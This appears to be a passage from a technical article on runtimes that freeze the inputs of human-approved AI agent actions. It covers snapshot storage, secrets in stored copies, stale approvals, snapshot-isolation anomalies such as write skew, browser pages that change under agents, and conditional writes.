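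BranchFS did much worse when Zhong and colleagues used it to build the Linux kernel, adding over two minutes to a 20-second build. Reading one large file is a poor test for a build, which opens thousands of small ones. Operations such as opening and listing files were more than 20 times slower on BranchFS than on the other filesystems they tested. YoloFS, which runs inside the kernel, matched plain ext4 in file speed and build time, but then took 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. The tests ran on a server with a 16-core AMD processor and an SSD. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, so they had an interest in the comparison, but a two-minute gap is too large for tuning to explain.

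Holding back writes can add almost no time, as in YoloFS, though a frozen run would also need a snapshot underneath. Copying results back is also fast for small changes. BranchFS committed 1 KB in 0.3 milliseconds and 1 MB in 2.1 milliseconds.

Cloning 50,000 package files takes less than a second. Leaving them out of the copy means downloading them again, which can take a minute and brings in files that nobody approved.

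Build caches are harder to handle, because a frozen run without them rebuilds everything. Aegis OS keeps the cache for Rust's build tool outside the folder it rolls back, so rollbacks don't erase it. For an approved deployment, though, a cache that the agent can write to is an unfrozen input. The runtime can either include the cache in the snapshot, where its blocks are shared like everything else's, or build slowly without it.

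### How long to keep the copies

The runtime has to keep a copy of the inputs at least until the approved command finishes, because scripts open some files late in their run. It can delete the copy as soon as the developer refuses or the request expires, so an expiry time limits storage as well as risk.

Teams may want to keep copies for longer, to find out later what a deployment ran. With 40 approvals a day and 5 MB of changes between approvals, 30 days of snapshots take up about 6 GB. Full copies of the 1 GB project would take up 1.2 TB. For older runs, the runtime can delete the file contents and keep only the list of files and their digests. If someone still has the old script, for example in Git, the digest can confirm that it is the one that ran.

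Deleting a snapshot may free less space than expected. A block stays on disk as long as any snapshot uses it, so removing one of 200 snapshots might free 5 MB or nothing. A developer who deletes a 10 GB folder gains no space until the last snapshot containing it is deleted.

Incremental copies of process memory are even easier to delete wrongly, because each one builds on those before it. Dong and colleagues warn that removing the oldest can break a newer checkpoint that depends on it. DeltaBox tracks these dependencies and deletes only what no remaining checkpoint needs. Planarian takes a new full checkpoint after a set number of incremental ones, which limits how many earlier copies each one depends on. Paused processes also fill memory faster than snapshots fill a disk. In DeltaBox, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints when the researchers switched off its clean-up and other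 limits.

On some Btrfs systems, an ordinary account can create snapshots but not delete them, so Zhao's runtime checks that it has permission to delete them before it uses snapshots. With a content-addressed store, the runtime has to mark the items in each pending approval as in use. Otherwise, a clean-up could delete them before the approved run, which would then fail.

### Passwords in stored copies

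Suppose a developer saves a private key in the project by mistake and deletes it ten minutes later. If someone approves an action in between and the runtime keeps copies for 30 days, the key stays on disk for about a month after the developer deletes it. Each copy gives an attacker another place to find it.

Copies of processes expose more sensitive data. TClone's desktop copies include browser cookies, login details, the clipboard and terminal sessions. A program's memory can also contain passwords that are stored on disk only in encrypted form, and saving that memory to a file writes them in readable form unless the runtime encrypts the file.

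Aegis OS keeps registered passwords out of its sandbox, so the agent's files and commands contain only placeholders for them, and a frozen copy would too. But if someone typed a password into `deploy.conf`, the clone would include it.

The runtime can leave the contents of known secret files out of the long-lived snapshot, keep them in a separate encrypted copy, and delete that copy when the run ends. If the log needs a digest of a secret, the digest should be keyed, because anyone who obtains a plain SHA-256 digest of a short password can hash millions of guesses until one matches.

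## What happens when the live system changes and the frozen copy does not?

On Monday an agent asks to deploy a new version of a website. The runtime freezes the pages and deploy.sh, and the developer approves the upload for Wednesday evening, when the site has few visitors. On Tuesday a colleague finds that the login page lets people into other customers' accounts, fixes it and uploads the fixed site. On Wednesday the runtime runs the frozen deployment as approved, and the old login page replaces the fixed one.

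Freezing caused this harm, because an ordinary run on Wednesday would have uploaded the repaired pages. The frozen run's digest still matched the approval, so nothing in the log looks unusual.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with an insurance claim. An agent is allowed to approve payouts below $5,000 without a senior reviewer, and it approves one of $4,800. Before the money goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which is above that limit. Freezing the payment would preserve the amount and the recipient, but the facts that justified the approval have changed.

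### How far can a runtime freeze each kind of input?

| Treatment | Examples | What the runtime keeps | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Scripts, configuration files, environment variables | The bytes | Whether anyone still wants that content |
| Branched | Databases on services such as Neon or Xata | A private version of the database from one moment | The rows in the live database |
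| Pinned to a version | Container images, files in cloud storage that keeps old versions | A digest or version number | Whether the owner still stores that version |
| None of these | Web pages, inboxes, account balances, cloud permissions | At most a record of what the person saw | Everything |

Pinning takes almost no storage because the owner keeps the data, but it works only with a version that doesn't change. A label such as "latest" can later refer to a different container image.

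Web pages, inboxes, balances and permissions are *live state*, data that keeps changing outside the frozen copy. A runtime can save a copy of a web page, but the copy's "Buy" button would still send the order to the live shop. It can also save a copy of a bank balance, but a payment would still draw on the live account.

Permissions shouldn't be frozen even where a copy is possible. If an administrator takes away the agent's right to deploy, an earlier copy of its permissions shouldn't let it deploy anyway. *Right to History* (2026) presents a control program for agents that handles this well. When a person approves a waiting action, the program reruns every check on the original action except the rule that made it wait, and it uses the agent's current permissions. It doesn't reserve the cost a second time. If the operator has set a time limit and nobody answers before it, the program treats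 the action as refused.

### How database branches work

A database stores its tables in *pages*, blocks of a few kilobytes each. On Neon, a hosting service for PostgreSQL, a branch starts as a pointer to its parent's state at one moment and stores only the pages it changes. According to Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?*, creating a branch takes seconds regardless of the database's size. Each branch has its own connection address and computing power, so a heavy command on the branch doesn't slow the live database.

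*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs for branching a database. Neon marks a position in the database's *write-ahead log*, its running record of every change, and each branch shares unchanged pages with its parent. Xata leaves PostgreSQL as it is and shares disk blocks underneath it, much as Btrfs does with files. Dolt keeps its tables in a content-addressed tree, so it can compare and merge branches as Git does with text.

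In tests, Neon took 25 times longer than Dolt to create branches and 1,500 times longer to switch between them. But Neon barely slowed ordinary reads and writes, whereas Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. An approval needs one short-lived branch, so taking a few seconds to create it matters less than it would for an agent that tries thousands of alternatives.

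On Databricks, users can also start a branch from a past moment in the parent's history. A runtime could snapshot its files and then create a branch from the same moment, so that the frozen script and data differ in time only by any mismatch between the two systems' clocks.

Some services use "branch" for something that contains no live data. According to a comparison of providers that Neon, a Supabase competitor, checked in September 2026, Supabase's preview branches start from the project's table definitions and sample data. This matters to anyone who relies on a branch as evidence.

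### Why a tested migration can still fail

A *migration* is a set of commands that changes how a database organises its data, for example by adding a column or a rule. Neon recommends testing it on a branch first and, if it works, applying the same migration to the live database. This is good practice, but the test covers only the data on the branch.

A migration might add a rule that no two customers may share an email address. It succeeds on Monday's branch, where no two customers do. On Tuesday someone registers twice with the same address, and on Wednesday the live database rejects the new rule, which at least makes the failure visible. A migration that deletes the `phone` column because it was empty on Monday could do more damage. If a colleague's new form began collecting phone numbers on Tuesday, the migration would delete them without an error.

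Other users' queries can also cause delays on the live database, whereas on a branch the migration has the database to itself. Many changes to a PostgreSQL table have to wait until every running query on that table has finished, and new queries queue up behind the change. One long report can turn a four-second migration into minutes of downtime. Ang and colleagues deliberately left other users out of their benchmark, so its timings can't predict these delays.

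The runtime can't avoid the problem by making the migrated branch the new live database, because that would discard every order since Monday. A few systems can merge the branch with the live data, but this is hard in general. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) notes that agents on Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and undid changes 50 times as often. It also calls for new methods of isolating many similar branches, since their changes must eventually be reconciled with the main database and with each other.

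A frozen script can run from its copy and still do its job, but a migration has to run on the live data, which it both reads and changes. A database branch is useful for rehearsing the migration and for showing the developer what it would do, such as which tables and rows it would change.

### What a consistent but old view allows

Database researchers have a precise account of what happens when a program reads an old view and then writes to current data. A *transaction* is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, define a set of rules called *snapshot isolation*:

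- A transaction gets a start time s. Its reads return the data that other transactions had committed by s, plus its own changes.
- When it is ready to finish, it gets a commit time c, which is later than every start or commit time so far.
- It commits only if no transaction that committed between s and c wrote an item that it also wrote. Otherwise the database cancels it. This rule is called *first-committer-wins*.

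A run from a frozen copy follows the rule for reading, with the moment of capture as s, but it has no rule for writing. In the website example, the deployment captured its inputs on Monday, the colleague's repair then wrote to the public site, and the deployment wrote to the same site on Wednesday. Under first-committer-wins, the database would have cancelled the deployment.

Without that rule, the result is what Berenson and colleagues call a *lost update*. In their example, two transactions both read the number 100. One adds 20 and commits 120. The other then adds 30 to the 100 it read earlier and writes 130, overwriting the first transaction's update.

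The reading rule prevents *read skew*, in which a transaction reads one item before someone's update and a related item after it, as in the torn copy that pairs an old script with a new configuration file. An atomic snapshot therefore gives an approved run consistent inputs, but they can be out of date by the time the run changes anything.

Berenson and colleagues point out that a transaction with a very old start time can read history without blocking other transactions, but the database will cancel it if it tries to change data that a newer transaction has updated. Under this rule, a deployment that waits two days on a site with several uploads a day would almost always be refused.

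### Two approvals and no backups

Under snapshot isolation, two transactions that each satisfy a rule on their own can still break it together. Suppose a company has two backups of its customer database, A and B, and must always keep at least one. One agent wants to delete A to save space, and another wants to delete B because it is in an old format.

| Time | Event | What the approver's frozen view shows | Live backups afterwards |
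|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Agent 1 asks to delete A | A and B exist | A, B |
| 14:01 | Agent 2 asks to delete B | A and B exist | A, B |
| 14:05 | The developer approves, and the runtime deletes A | A and B exist | B |
| 14:06 | A colleague approves, and the runtime deletes B | A and B exist | None |

Each person saw an accurate and complete view of the system at 14:00 or 14:01 and made a sensible decision, and nobody altered either action. In database researchers' notation, r1[B] means that transaction 1 reads B, w1[A] that it writes A, and c1 that it commits. The sequence is r1[B] r2[A] w1[A] w2[B] c1 c2. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) gives the same sequence, with x and y in place of the backups, as one that snapshot isolation permits. Because the transactions write different items, the first-committer-wins rule lets both commit. This anomaly is called *write skew*.

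Ports and Grittner (2012), in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, use the example of two doctors who are both on call. Two transactions each check that at least two doctors are on call and then take one of them off, which leaves none. If the transactions ran one after the other, the later one would see a single doctor and stop. Ports and Grittner list several remedies, which would work for backups as follows:

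- The deletion locks the records of both backups, checks that both exist and then deletes one. An overlapping deletion has to wait for the lock.
- Every deletion also changes one shared record, such as a counter. Two overlapping deletions then write the same item, and first-committer-wins cancels one of them.
- The database enforces the rule itself and refuses to delete the last backup.
- The database runs in *serializable* mode, which guarantees a result that the transactions could have produced by running one at a time. In Ports and Grittner's tests, PostgreSQL's version of this mode cost less than 7% in performance compared with snapshot isolation.

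Customers of some databases have to handle the problem themselves. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes an Amazon database that offers only snapshot isolation. Its designers recommend locks and table designs that force conflicting transactions to write the same item.

These remedies work inside a transaction, which usually lasts milliseconds. A runtime can't reasonably keep a transaction open while a person decides, so the agent checks the backups in one transaction and deletes one in another, minutes or days later. Even serializable mode doesn't detect changes made between the two, so the deleting transaction has to check both backups again.

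A rule in the backup service seems the best remedy, because it also stops someone who deletes a backup by hand, but someone has to anticipate the conflict. According to Ports and Grittner, finding write skew in advance means comparing each transaction with every other that might overlap with it. This wasn't feasible for Wisconsin's court system, where over 20 programmers were writing new queries. It would probably be even harder with agents, since they write new commands all day.

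### Browser agents and pages that keep changing

No runtime can freeze the web page that a browser agent acts on. In *Atomicity for Agents*, a team at Ohio State University tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed after the agent had looked at them. The models typically needed 5 to 15 seconds for each step. The tests did not include human approval, but a page can change just as easily while a person decides whether to approve an action.

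The team built nine pages that change on a fixed schedule and added five real websites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance.

| Kind of change | Cases | Example | Agents that failed every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5 | A subscription box appears where the "Enter" button was | 7 of 10 |
| Data | 7 | A ticket that the agent may buy for up to $600 rises from $500 to $700 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | 2 | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

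The three agents that coped with layout changes identify a button by its place in the page's code, while the others click on a point on the screen. Identifying the right button didn't help when the price next to it had changed.

The team's defence records every relevant change to the page while the model is working and checks the record just before the action. If anything has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The team added this to one of the agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case failed at least once without the defence, and a warning in the agent's instructions made no difference. No case failed with the defence, which added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

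That result is weaker than it looks because a defence that cancelled every action would also have had zero failures. All 14 cases involved a change, so the main test doesn't show how often the defence would stop a legitimate action. The team acknowledges that rotating advertisements can cause needless interruptions. On a page where a share price changes every few seconds, an agent with this defence might never act.

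The check also leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. In 2,000 further trials that timed changes to fall in this gap, five got past the check. The paper therefore proposes that browsers accept an action together with a precondition, such as a digest of the relevant part of the page, and carry it out only if the precondition still holds.

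This would close the gap in the browser but not the one between the browser and the shop. The shop charges the price on its server, and a page can still show $500 after that price has changed to $700. The order would have to include the $600 limit, so that the shop rejects it if the price is higher. Stock exchanges have long accepted such orders, known as limit orders.

### Freezing the action and testing the live system

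A safer runtime would freeze what the action is and test stated conditions on the live system just before it takes effect. For the website, it would work like this:

1. On Monday the runtime freezes the pages, the script and the other inputs, and records that the public site is at version 41.
2. The approval window shows the frozen content and the conditions: the site is still at version 41, the agent may still deploy, and it is no later than 20:00 on Wednesday.
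3. The developer approves the content and the conditions together, and one digest covers both.
4. On Wednesday the runtime tests the conditions on the live system. The site is at version 42, so the runtime stops and shows the developer Tuesday's change.
5. If every condition had held, the runtime would have run the frozen copy.

| What changes after the approval | With a frozen copy alone | With live conditions as well |
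|---|---|---|
| Someone edits deploy.sh | The approved text runs | The approved text runs |
| A colleague uploads a security fix | The run removes the fix | The run stops if the site's version is a condition |
| The company blocks the vendor of an approved payment | The payment goes out | The payment stops if the vendor's status is a condition |
| Someone deletes the other backup | The last backup disappears | The deletion stops if the other backup is a condition |
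| Something changes that nobody made a condition | The run goes ahead | The run goes ahead |
| The live system changes just after the test | The run goes ahead | The run goes ahead, unless the target tests and acts in one step |

Choosing the conditions is as hard as listing the files that a run reads. A good default is to require that whatever the run will overwrite has not changed since the request appeared, which the runtime can check without understanding the action. This rule applies first-committer-wins to approvals. It would have saved the login page but not the backups, because each deletion depended on something it didn't write. To protect the backups, the runtime would also need to check the facts that the agent or the person relied on.

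Bhadane and colleagues describe a controller that stores every input behind a decision, including the policy version and the approver's authority, and treats the approval as stale if any of them changes. They replayed 42 scripted cases through it. Of the 23 actions that should not have taken effect, 15 did when the system relied on the earlier approval, and one did when it rechecked. That action was valid when it started, but the facts changed before the outside system finished.

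The controller sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a reviewer instead of 5, which gave people more work. Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases and the rules themselves, and the system they compared against is designed never to recheck. They say an ordinary policy check just before execution could catch many of the same changes.

A separate test shows why the conditions should be specific. In five cases, 10 to 20 irrelevant events occurred while an approval was waiting. A version of the controller that reacted to any change repeated its decision 74 times and cancelled all five valid approvals. The version that tracked only the relevant inputs did neither. In the main test, however, it held up one harmless action because the amount had changed, even though it was still within the same limit. A condition such as "below $5,000" would have avoided that, but it should apply only if the person was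 approving a range rather than one particular amount.

### Closing the last gap

If the runtime tests a condition and then sends the action separately, the live system can change in between. Combining both in one tool call, as Lilienthal and Hong did, shortens this gap but doesn't remove it. To close the gap, the target system has to do the test and the change as a single operation.

Databases can do this. Suppose the website's server keeps each upload in its own folder, and a database record names the folder that visitors see. The frozen deployment uploads its pages to a new folder, where they do no harm, and then runs one command:

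`UPDATE site SET current = 43 WHERE current = 41`

If the record contains 42, the command changes nothing and the repaired login page stays online. Many web services and cloud storage systems offer a similar feature called a *conditional write*. The request includes the version it is meant to replace, and the server rejects the request if the current version is different.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to the state of the data and to a single use. In the paper's example, a person approves marking an invoice as paid, and the approval no longer applies if the company blocks the vendor in the meantime. With PostgreSQL, EffectMatch also locks the relevant tables, makes the change inside an open transaction, compares what changed with what the person approved, and only then commits. This comparison catches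 side effects too, such as a database rule that sends an unapproved notification.

EffectMatch was tested on three public database tasks with deliberately introduced extra writes, missing rows and altered values. Running the commands directly committed all 27 faulty results. EffectMatch committed none of them and allowed all nine correct runs. Its locks last only as long as the change takes, so other users don't have to wait while a person decides.

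EffectMatch can do much less when the target is a remote service that can't keep a change pending. If EffectMatch controls the only route to the service, it can build the request from the approved content and attach a key that prevents duplicates. Otherwise it can only restrict the request, examine the result afterwards and block later steps if something is wrong. It can't undo a payment that has gone through. For an email, the best any runtime can do is run a test just before sending, because the mail system can't make delivery conditional.

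### Should a stale approval lapse?

One view is that an approval should lapse when the situation behind it changes, and after a short time in any case. In *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state and expires after 15 minutes, and an approver's absence never counts as consent. In one example, where a program publishes a make-up quiz, the person approves the quiz, the students, the opening times and a digest of the questions, on the condition that nobody has attempted the quiz and it isn't already online. If anything has changed, the program has to stop and prepare a new request.

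The opposite view is that the developer approved exactly this content and should get it. A team that tests a release on Monday doesn't want Tuesday's untested edits in Wednesday's upload. A rule that only the newest version may go online would also block a *rollback*, a return to an older version because the new one is faulty. A rollback can be the most urgent kind of deployment. If any change cancels an approval, anyone who can cause a change can block the action.

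Each view is partly right. The runtime should keep the content exactly as approved, because nobody has reviewed a mixture of Monday's pages and Tuesday's repair. But the permission to run that content should lapse when a stated condition fails. On Wednesday, the runtime should therefore stop before uploading anything and show the developer both versions. If the developer still wants the old pages, a new approval can cover the same frozen copy, on the condition that the live version is still 42.

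Stopping can be unsafe. If the approved action blocks a stolen credit card or disconnects a server that is leaking data, the harm continues while the runtime waits for an answer. Such actions should have few conditions and a long expiry time.

A fifteen-minute expiry time is sensible for a quiz but too short for a release planned two days ahead. Expiry is the only protection against changes that nobody thought to write a condition for, so it should be shortest for actions that are hard to undo and depend on many live facts, such as a large payment. A deployment that checks the site's version and keeps the old folder for rollback can safely wait two days.
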